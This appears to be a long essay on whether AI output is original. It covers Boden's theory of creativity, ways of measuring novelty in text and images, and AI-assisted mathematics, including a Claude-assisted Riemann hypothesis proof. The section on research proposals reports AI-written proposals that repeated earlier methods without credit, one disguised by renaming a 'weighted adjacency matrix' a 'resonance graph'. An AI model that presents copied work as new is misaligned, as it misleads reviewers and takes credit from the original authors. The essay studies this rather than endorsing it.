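Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software for running agents. They saw nearly all the same failures, so the first model and its software were probably not the only cause. They plan to test more papers with newer models.

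The agents lacked skills close to those Polanyi thought apprentices learn by watching a master, such as knowing when a result is good enough and when to give up on an approach. Papers rarely record these decisions, but the agents' logs do. Kirgis and colleagues have released the logs for the paper that is now public, along with the experts' reviews. Future models could learn from such records, but these agents gave up on their best ideas within ten hours, and a model that imitated them would learn to do the same.

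## Telling new work from recombination and copying

Reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiments rated AI ideas as less novel after people had carried them out, so a reader's impression is a poor guide to whether an idea is new. Comparing the idea with earlier work is a better test. Critics who say that an AI "only recombines" its training data have such a comparison in mind, but the phrase is too vague to test.

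### Why "it only recombines" is too vague

Every sentence recombines words, and every proof recombines axioms and rules of inference. Euclid's original proof that there are infinitely many primes was a recombination in this sense, and so is a pupil's copy of it. A critic who calls a work unoriginal because it recombines existing parts therefore has to specify how large those parts are and whether anyone had already put them together in that way. Size matters because all novelists reuse words, but a novelist who reuses another's chapters is copying.

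New combinations are also easy to make. A program that picked tokens at random would almost always produce a sequence that was new but useless.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She writes that people value a combination of ideas only if they can find an intelligible link between its parts, so combining ideas is not like shaking marbles in a bag. For example, cartoonists used to draw Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, as a newt, and readers enjoyed this because they knew he was fond of newts. A drawing of him as a randomly chosen animal might have been just as new, but it would not have been funny without that link.

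### New to whom, and in what way

Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl still thought of it herself. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A historian of literature cares about historical creativity, but someone who wants to know what a mind or a program can do should care about psychological creativity.

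The talkie model's decoding function was new only in the psychological sense. Programmers have written many such functions, but talkie's training text came from before 1931 and should have contained none of them. With an ordinary language model, nobody can tell whether an output is new to the model without searching its training data, which may well include *Macbeth*. People's own accounts of whether their work is new aren't reliable either. At eleven, Helen Keller wrote "The Frost King", a story that turned out to follow a published tale closely. Somebody had apparently communicated the tale to her some years earlier, but she had no memory of it.

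*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three ways to arrive at a new idea. People can combine familiar ideas, as Shakespeare did with sleep and knitting. They can explore a style of thinking by following its rules to ideas nobody has had before, as a composer does when writing another fugue. They can also change the rules to allow ideas that the old rules excluded.

Boden thought combining ideas was the hardest of these for a computer. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but choosing the pairs worth having takes an enormous amount of general knowledge. JAPE, a joke-writing program from the 1990s, managed without it by using strict templates and a network of more than 30,000 items that recorded the meanings, sounds and spellings of words. It produced riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models now contain much of the knowledge that JAPE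 lacked, so this obstacle is far smaller than it was in 2009.

### A ladder of novelty

Boden's distinctions suggest a five-level scale of originality. The two lowest levels are forms of copying, and the other three roughly match exploring within existing rules, combining ideas and changing the rules.

| Rung | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Nothing | An image generator reproduces a photograph from its training data |
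| Paraphrase | The wording | An AI-written proposal renames the parts of a published method |
| Known method on a new case | The result | A street artist draws another passer-by |
| New link between fields | The connection | William Harvey describes the heart as a pump |
| New concept | What counts as possible | Friedrich August Kekulé proposes that benzene is a ring |

The example of verbatim copying comes from *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026). Levine and Weiss trained several versions of an image generator on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, and one version mostly reproduced those photographs.

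*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes an AI-written proposal that paraphrased an existing paper. Si and colleagues had published the proposal as an example of their program's work. It set out a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers, which a 2023 paper had already proposed. The two methods matched step by step, but the proposal called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected) a "resonance graph". The 2023 team confirmed the match, which expert reviewers in the original experiment had not noticed.

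Harvey connected hearts and pumps, both of which his readers already knew about. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would rank at the same level. Kekulé instead proposed a structure that chemists' assumptions ruled out. According to Boden, they had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. He closed the string into a ring, which created a new area of chemistry that others spent many years exploring.

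To use the ladder, a reader looks for the closest earlier work and asks what the new piece adds to it. A more thorough search can move a piece down the ladder, as it did with the resonance graph, but never up, so a high placing is always provisional.

Work on the same rung can differ widely in value. Pascal's calculator applied a known method to a new case whenever somebody gave it a new sum. AlphaGo's move 37 is on the same rung, because AlphaGo explored what the rules of Go allow without changing them, yet the move astonished professional players. Boden thinks most of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart and Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it.

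She also admits that nobody can draw a sharp line between exploring rules and changing them. Even a small change to a rule allows something that wasn't possible before, so a critic has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Experts in the subject therefore have to decide what belongs at the upper end of the ladder, and they may disagree.

### Whether people do anything but recombine

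Many people who defend AI's originality reply that humans only recombine too. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued as early as 1748 that the imagination can only join, rearrange, enlarge or shrink the materials that the senses supply. Someone who imagines a golden mountain, for example, combines the ideas of gold and a mountain.

Some evidence for this view comes from citations. In "Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact" (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million scientific papers. They compared how often papers cited each pair of journals together with how often they would have if citations had been shuffled at random. The most successful papers cited mostly very conventional pairs and a few very unusual ones. About 9% of papers with this mixture were among the most-cited 5%, nearly twice the share expected by chance. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan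 later found that papers pairing journals for the first time were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run, but tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

This shows that unusual combinations often go with success in science. It can't show that scientists do nothing but combine existing ideas, because a reference list can contain only work that already exists. If a paper introduced an entirely new concept, the method would still record it as a combination of old journals.

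Boden's account of changing the rules is a better reply than denying that people recombine. Kekulé did combine two familiar things, carbon atoms and rings, as a defender of Hume could say, but his proposal mattered because the accepted rules for building molecules had excluded it. Almost any discovery becomes a recombination when divided into small enough parts. This is true of both Kekulé's ring and a language model's output, so calling them recombinations doesn't distinguish people from machines or show that they are equally original.

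People can also have more to combine than imitators do, even if both combine ideas in the same way, because people can observe new things. In January 1610 Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter and found moons he could not have discovered by recombining earlier texts. Hume's theory allows for this, since he thought the senses provide the mind's materials. An imitator gets all its materials from its sources, unless someone lets it run experiments or look things up.

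### Counting new word sequences

The simplest way to measure a language model's novelty is to split its output into overlapping sequences of $n$ words and count how many never occur in the training data. Suppose the training data consists of "the old man fed the cat" and "she saw the ducks", and the model writes "the old man fed the ducks".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | New sequences | Share that is new |
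|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 words | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 words | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 5 words | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 words | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The same sentence can count as entirely old or entirely new, depending on the length of the word sequences checked against the training data. The percentage of new sequences means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the percentage for human writing that was not in the training data.

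In 2021, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues compared the novelty of text from GPT-2 and some smaller models with that of human text. The models' text was less novel in short sequences and at least as novel in longer ones, although GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. By contrast, in 2024 William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar found that text from Pythia, a newer family of models, was more novel than human text in short sequences but less novel in sequences of more than four tokens. Larger models copied more, as did models sampled in ways that favour likely tokens.

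The two studies used different models, training data and human texts, any of which could explain the disagreement. The choice of human text matters a good deal because an article about a recent event will contain names and phrases that older training data could not have included. This makes human writing look more original even when it contains no new ideas.

A larger problem is that counting word sequences measures wording rather than ideas. If somebody replaced every fifth word of a stolen essay with a synonym, no five-word sequence would survive, and the essay would score as almost entirely new. The method can also mark new work as old. When Turing answered Lovelace's objection, he quoted her sentence, and a count would mark that part of his paper as old even though he was using it in a new argument. Such counts are good at detecting verbatim copying but nearly useless for judging higher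 degrees of originality.

### Comparing meanings

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, tried to catch paraphrases by comparing meanings. They used an embedding, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If $\phi(y)$ is the list for the model's output and $\phi(d)$ is the list for a training document $d$, the novelty of the output is

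$$\min_{d}\,\big(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The minimum picks out the training document closest in meaning, so one close match is enough to make the output unoriginal.

The researchers split the training data into passages of 512 tokens and retrieved the 100 that looked most similar to each output. They then used a slower, more exact program to compare pieces of the output with those passages, and divided each similarity score by the typical score for human writing that was not in the training data. A result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as a person's writing typically is, and a higher result means it is less novel.

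SmolLM and SmolLM2 are two families of small models with public training data. When the models continued documents that people had started, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. With no document to continue, both stayed closer to their training data. Further training to follow instructions made the models' output more novel. Within SmolLM2, the version with 1.7 billion parameters was less novel than the one with 360 million, consistent with the finding that larger Pythia models copied more.

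Errors can score as novel under this method, because a false statement may resemble nothing in the training data. Davydov and colleagues therefore included only correct answers when they tested the models on questions with known answers, but their own example shows how hard that is. The question was what happens if you swallow gum. The basic model's answer, that it isn't harmful, scored 4.88. The instruction-trained model's answer, which mentioned a blockage in the digestive system, scored 0.51, meaning it was much more novel. The researchers accepted both, although the reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system. Blockages are very rare, so some of the second answer's novelty may be exaggeration.

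The method also compares each piece of output with only one training passage at a time. An answer that took half its content from one passage and half from another might not be close to either, so it could score as new even if the model had added nothing. A new argument would still score as less original for using an old premise, as it does when word sequences are compared. Only the companies that build the largest models can run this test on them, because the training data isn't published.

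### Comparing stories one feature at a time

Both methods give a text a single score, but a story can have an ordinary plot and an unusual setting. *GENIE* (2026) describes a way to score such features separately. For each writing prompt, such as "Write a story about a dinosaur and a computer", a language model generates questions about the stories that might result. It sorts the questions under six headings, including plot, setting, style and point of view. Another model answers the questions for the story being scored and for a collection of other stories. The story's novelty on a feature is the average difference between the answers for that story and the answers for the collection.

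Suppose that eight stories out of ten take place in a lighthouse and the other two on the moon. If two answers count as either identical or completely different, a new story on the moon scores 0.8 for setting and another lighthouse story scores 0.2. (The real method grades similarity on a four-point scale.)

To check the measure, the researchers took 100 stories written by language models and changed one feature at a time, in one case retelling the story in the collective voice of some canned goods. They also paraphrased the stories without changing any of these features. They then compared how much each change moved the scores, in units of the scores' usual variation. Changing the plot raised the *GENIE* score for plot by 0.71, while paraphrasing had an average effect of only 0.03. A rival measure based on shared word sequences rose by 0.93 when the plot changed and by 1.29 when only the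 wording did, so it would rate a reworded story as more original than one with a new plot.

The researchers also tried to make models write more original stories by showing a model its first story and asking for a different one. This raised the scores by at most 0.03 on any feature, while deliberately changing a story's point of view raised the score for that feature by 0.35.

These figures don't show how models compare with people, because all 3,404 stories in the collection came from 21 language models. A story scores as novel if other models rarely write anything like it. If a model copied a plot from an obscure human novel that no other model had used, the copy would score as highly original. The measure is best for checking whether models repeat one another, and the researchers have tested it only on fiction.

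### Borrowed ideas in research proposals

The resonance graph was one of 50 AI-written research documents that Gupta and Pruthi examined for copying. Of these, 36 were proposals they generated with Si and colleagues' program, four were proposals Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist. They asked 13 experts to assume the documents were plagiarised and look for the sources. The experts gave a score of 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if much of it was a mixture of two or three.

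When an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies. They confirmed a 5 for seven of the 50 documents and a 4 for five, or 24% in total. The figure was 36% when they included cases where they could not reach the earlier authors. Experts rated only two documents as completely original.

The instruction to look for plagiarism could have made the experts too ready to find it, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered a score by two points or more. But busy experts could also have missed some sources. More seriously, the study has no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers also borrow methods and reinvent them without knowing it, so an expert told to assume plagiarism would presumably find some in their proposals too. The results show that AI proposals often repeat earlier work without credit,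 but not that they do so more often than people's proposals.

It is also unclear whether the program took each method from the papers it looked up, from its training data, or from neither. In Boden's terms, none of the copied methods was historically new, and the study can't show whether any was new to the model.

Software was little help in finding the sources. The program that wrote the proposals already checked for similar papers, but this check rejects only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks on proposals that they had asked GPT-4o to plagiarise from 480 published papers. A language model given both the proposal and the original paper detected the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the paper through an academic search engine, it succeeded 51% or 68% of the time, depending on the model. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none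 of the 36 proposals they gave it, and OpenScholar, a search system that covers 45 million papers, also caught none.

Recognising a paraphrase is therefore much easier than finding what it paraphrases. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often these checks would wrongly flag an original one. For a reader using the ladder, searching for the closest earlier work takes the most work, and an automatic check does very little of that search.

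### Pictures made from patches

For some image generators, researchers can calculate what the recombination will produce. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) studied diffusion models in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. To train such a model, developers add random noise to images, and a network learns to estimate the originals. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

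If a network did this perfectly, it would only ever make copies. Let $x_i$ be the training images, $y$ a noisy image and $\sigma$ the amount of noise. Leaving aside some rescaling, the best estimate of the original is a weighted average of the training images:

$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Training images closer to $y$ get more weight. For example, suppose there are two single-pixel training images, with brightness 0 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.6. With a lot of noise ($\sigma = 0.5$), the weights are 40% and 60%, so the estimate is 0.6. With little noise ($\sigma = 0.1$), the second image gets more than 99.99% of the weight. As the noise falls, the picture moves towards one training image, which increases that image's weight and pulls the picture closer still, until it is an exact copy. A new picture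 can therefore only come from a model that does the training task imperfectly.

Kamb and Ganguli identify two limits that cause such a failure in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Each pixel can depend only on the pixels near it, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs, except near the edges. Their formula for the best possible estimate under these limits is similar, but it compares small patches instead of whole images. Different parts of the picture can then move towards patches from different training images. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

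The theory's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could draw only those two. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the theory allows any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes satisfy this rule if every stripe is at least two pixels thick. On a grid of 32 × 32 pixels whose top and bottom edges join, 4,870,846 pictures meet this condition, including the two originals, and many pictures without stripes also satisfy the rule. Nearly all of these pictures are new, although every patch in them resembles one from the training data. As with the old man and the ducks, whether the result is a copy depends on the size of the parts we compare.

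The theory also predicts what particular trained networks will draw. The researchers adjusted the formula's patch size to suit each network, gave both the same starting noise, and compared the resulting images of handwritten digits, clothes, objects and faces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the typical score was around 0.9 or higher. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of drawing, each pixel depends only on others within a few pixels of it, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many there are elsewhere.

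Levine and Weiss argue that dependence on nearby pixels is not enough to explain why such pictures are new. They trained several versions of a generator on the same 1,000 faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version drew fairly realistic new faces. A version in which each pixel could depend on a wider area made copies, as the patch theory would predict, and one with a narrower area made distorted faces. But reducing the number of channels, which limits how much information the network can carry, produced blurred faces even though the area stayed the same. They also tested networks that weren't restricted to nearby pixels. The widest copied its training images, while narrower ones made new pictures. They conclude that realistic new images require a network whose limits suit its subject.

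The patch theory is also less accurate for generators with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect one another. Its agreement with the output of one such model fell to 0.77, and the model often produced a recognisable object where the theory predicted a jumble of patches. The transformers behind language models rely on attention, so the calculation can't simply be applied to text.

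## Originality in AI results in mathematics and science

Kamb and Ganguli could calculate what an image generator would draw, but nobody can yet do this for the language models that now produce mathematical proofs. To judge whether one of these proofs is original, people have to investigate its history. They can ask whether the answer was already in the training data or a user's messages, and whether the method was new or combined known methods in a new way. They can also ask how much people guided the work and who has checked the result.

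An original proof from one of these systems is good evidence against the claim that everything an AI produces is derivative. It is only weak evidence about what imitation alone can produce, because these systems also learned from judges.

### Old answers and a new one

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists on his website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of these previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this a misrepresentation. His site marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved these ten.

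The search was still useful, since the plagiarism checkers in Gupta and Pruthi's study mostly failed at the same task of finding the earlier work behind an idea. But the "unsolved" label on the website meant only that one well-informed person had not read a solution.

That explanation is much less likely for the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns the maximum number of pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large $n$ this maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Mathematicians had been working on it for 80 years,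 so a forgotten paper with the answer would have been hard to miss. A model that answered as mathematicians usually did would probably have wrongly agreed with Erdős.

Some AI results are valuable even though the theorem and its proof are old. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic has since produced a version of the proof that a computer can check. Anthropic describes only the verification as new, and contrasts it with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which it says produced new mathematics.

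### When the source may be a prompt

A search of published papers can't always show whether a result is original, because a model may get an idea from its users. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and a famous open problem was whether they can break down, for example by giving a fluid infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working on the problem in a personal capacity, posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down under such a force.

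The two sides then argued about credit. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a rival. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

Buckmaster was also concerned about his own use of OpenAI's tools, which matters more for originality. If a researcher discusses unfinished work with a company's model, the company may have a record of unpublished ideas, and an outsider can't tell whether that record later influenced the company's other systems. Buckmaster's concern is not evidence that this happened, and two teams can easily reach similar results independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Comparing the finished papers wouldn't settle the question,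 which would require OpenAI's records of what its agents had read and what they were trained on.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, at least part of the discovery was in the prompts. Claude may still have added something, but the only way to tell how much is to compare the researchers' messages with its answers. A search of the literature would not have turned up the group's findings, so the whole result would have looked original.

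These worries have already changed how some people work. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, avoided AI while he worked on the Riemann hypothesis. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, said this was partly because Masullo did not fully trust such systems with his ideas. His ideas could end up in a model's proof without credit to him.

### The Riemann hypothesis

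Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians came to regard it as the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of $s$ is the endless sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that all its other zeros lie on the critical line, which is the set of complex numbers with a real part of ½.

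The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. As Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes, a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by just 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for all but small $x$ is less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

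which is about 1.1 million when $x$ is a trillion. Without the hypothesis, nobody could guarantee anything nearly as good for numbers too large to check by counting.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, in which he wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof "working with Claude". He did not publish a paper. Instead he released about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. (He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Several outlets reported this as a fact, but it was a joke, for which he later apologised.)

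### Who did what

Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, and he says he chose the strategy. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar but easier statement. That statement concerns equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + x$ in arithmetic where the numbers start again from 0 when they reach a prime $p$. Such an equation has roughly $p$ solutions, and the statement limits how far the exact number can be from $p$. For this equation, the limit is $2\sqrt{p}$.

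Stepanov built a polynomial in which each solution is a root repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. If each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. He used derivatives, a tool from calculus, to show that the roots repeat. Ordinary whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't work for them.

Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated roots with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. News reports of the note differ about whose idea this was. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with finding the substitute and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the whole step, which Alpöge expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

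A toy calculation shows why the length matters. Let $R$ be the error in the predicted number of primes up to $x$, and suppose that a chain of $m$ lifts proves that

$$mR \le x + m^2, \quad\text{so that}\quad R \le \frac{x}{m} + m.$$

If $x$ is a trillion, a chain of either 1,000 or a billion lifts limits the error only to about a billion, while a chain of a million, the square root of a trillion, limits it to 2 million. The real argument similarly balances a benefit that grows in proportion to the number of lifts against a penalty that grows with its square. Given such an inequality, finding the best length takes one line of calculus. The hard part was presumably showing that so long a chain can be controlled at all.

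Alpöge writes in the note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The note includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, which he says Claude compiled. In a footnote he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a remark to The New York Times, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* On this account, people steered the work much more at the start than at the end.

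The account comes from one participant, whose employer makes Claude and whose employer's shares had begun trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. A computer can check the proof, but the division of credit depends on his honesty and memory. A full record of the conversations would be better evidence of it than a summary.

### What Lean certified

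Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to check that computer code works correctly, as Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. It can check mathematics too, because it treats a proof as a kind of program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Joining it to a proof of "if B, then C" gives a proof of "if A, then C". A small part of Lean called the kernel rejects any join that doesn't fit.

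A proof can pass the kernel's check and still fail to settle the problem. The code might prove a different statement from the one in the original problem, or it might rely on a hidden, unproved assumption. The kernel might have a bug, or the files might contain code that interferes with the checking.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, not from Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it as part of a larger project. The statement is that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is ½. The zeta function has no proper value at 1, but Lean's functions must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one and the statement excludes that point. Checking a proof's opening statement largely means reading such details.

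On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied on no additional unproved assumptions.

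To guard against bugs, the checkers used Lean's official kernel and several others, some written in different programming languages. Mint (2026) reports that two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from an inert copy, so nothing hidden in the original files could affect the outcome. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran their own checks, and Rubinstein's found no errors.

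Such confidence in a new proof is rare. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees spent years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. He then spent more than a decade producing a version that a computer could check. The computer check of the Riemann hypothesis proof took about a day, and people have been trying to understand the proof ever since.

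The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but news reports often mention it together with other claims that have weaker support. One is an extension that the organisation Axiom Math announced on 29 November. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the extension's code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and that somebody still has to check them against the literature.

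| Claim | Standing in late November or early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Certified, statement and proof |
| Generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions | Proved in the same code, but outside the joint certificate |
| Axiom Math's extension to further zeta functions | Compiles, but depends on three outside theorems |
| Extended Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge expects it to follow "with more time" |
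| Riemann hypothesis (Masullo) | Incomplete draft, which mathematicians are reading |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Appears correct to mathematicians, but not fully vetted |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | A 79-page paper that relies on a numerical certificate the team had not released |

### Shorter versions and Rubinstein's exposition

Most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a version of 76,000 lines, which is 99.6% shorter and also passed independent checks. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines.

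The central argument, which Rubinstein has explained in 15 steps, depends on a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by $2^{20}$ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if it is smaller than that, it must be zero. The proof constructs more elaborate objects that are divisible by high powers of certain primes, and it limits how large they can be. If the number of primes differed too much from the prediction, these objects would be more divisible than their size allows. The difference must therefore be small enough to force every relevant zero onto the critical line.

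Two much longer write-ups, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are attempts to restate the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. Root.cz notes that AI did much of the writing and that nobody has yet completed an independent human review. A mistake in either wouldn't affect the certified proof, but it could mislead readers about which ideas the proof uses.

### Whether the ideas are new

In March 2026, before anyone had a proof, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created". The alternative, he said, was to discover a new connection between two previously separate areas. He did not expect this soon. In October he speculated that people and AI together might manage it by 2050.

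So far nobody has identified a new type of mathematics in the proof. After a preliminary reading, Tao said that it seems to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other subjects. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reacting to an AI-made breakdown of the code, wrote that it contained basically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz that the result builds on the work of many mathematicians (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

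The case for a new connection is better. Rubinstein's exposition links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, and Root.cz calls the link surprising. However, mathematicians had long suspected such a connection. In 1940 André Weil, who proved the statement that Stepanov later reproved, compared the relationship between whole numbers and such equations to the Rosetta Stone, on which scholars could read one text and had to decipher another. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile used the same image for the new result. He told Scientific American that if the proof was correct and understood, it would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that had been only partly connected, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

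The result seems to meet Tao's standard only loosely, because it completes a connection that people had been trying to make for more than 80 years. It belongs provisionally among new links between fields on the ladder of novelty. It may move up if specialists decide that a chain of lifts as long as the square root of $x$ is a new concept, or down if an older paper turns out to contain the main step.

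Even if the proof failed Tao's test entirely, that would not make it a copy. Tao was predicting what the problem would require, and he may have been wrong. Perhaps existing mathematics was enough, and nobody had been able to keep so much of it in mind at once.

Earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone to the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford similarly told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof used many things "that people had toyed with", but perhaps had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The proof recombined existing ideas, but in a way that no specialist had managed.

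Keating thought at first glance that Alpöge and Claude's proof was completely different from OpenAI's, and Bloom found it more algebraic. Alpöge's timeline begins on the day of OpenAI's announcement, but these readings suggest that he and Claude did not simply extend OpenAI's proof. They don't show that the ideas are new to mathematics.

Not all of the ideas are Claude's. The plan to adapt Stepanov's argument to whole numbers came from Alpöge, who got it from a long line of number theorists. He credits Claude with making the plan work, using methods he had not thought of and doesn't yet fully understand. A model that only repeated its sources could not have done that, because no source contained a way to make the plan work.

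### The rival draft and the prize

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Masullo also had a proof. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. His incomplete draft is about 900 pages, and he said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Conrad, Masullo's former adviser, knows the work well but is not a neutral judge. He told The New York Times that the proof was credible, had no major gaps, and took a completely different approach from Alpöge and Claude's.

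The difference in approach makes it unlikely that Claude had absorbed Masullo's ideas. If the draft holds up, it will also weaken one argument for the AI's superiority. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think "any human was about to find this". He was talking about Alpöge and Claude's proof, which he had not yet seen in full, and he may well be right about that particular argument. But a person may have been close to proving the same theorem in another way. The AI was certainly faster, taking six weeks compared with nearly 12 years.

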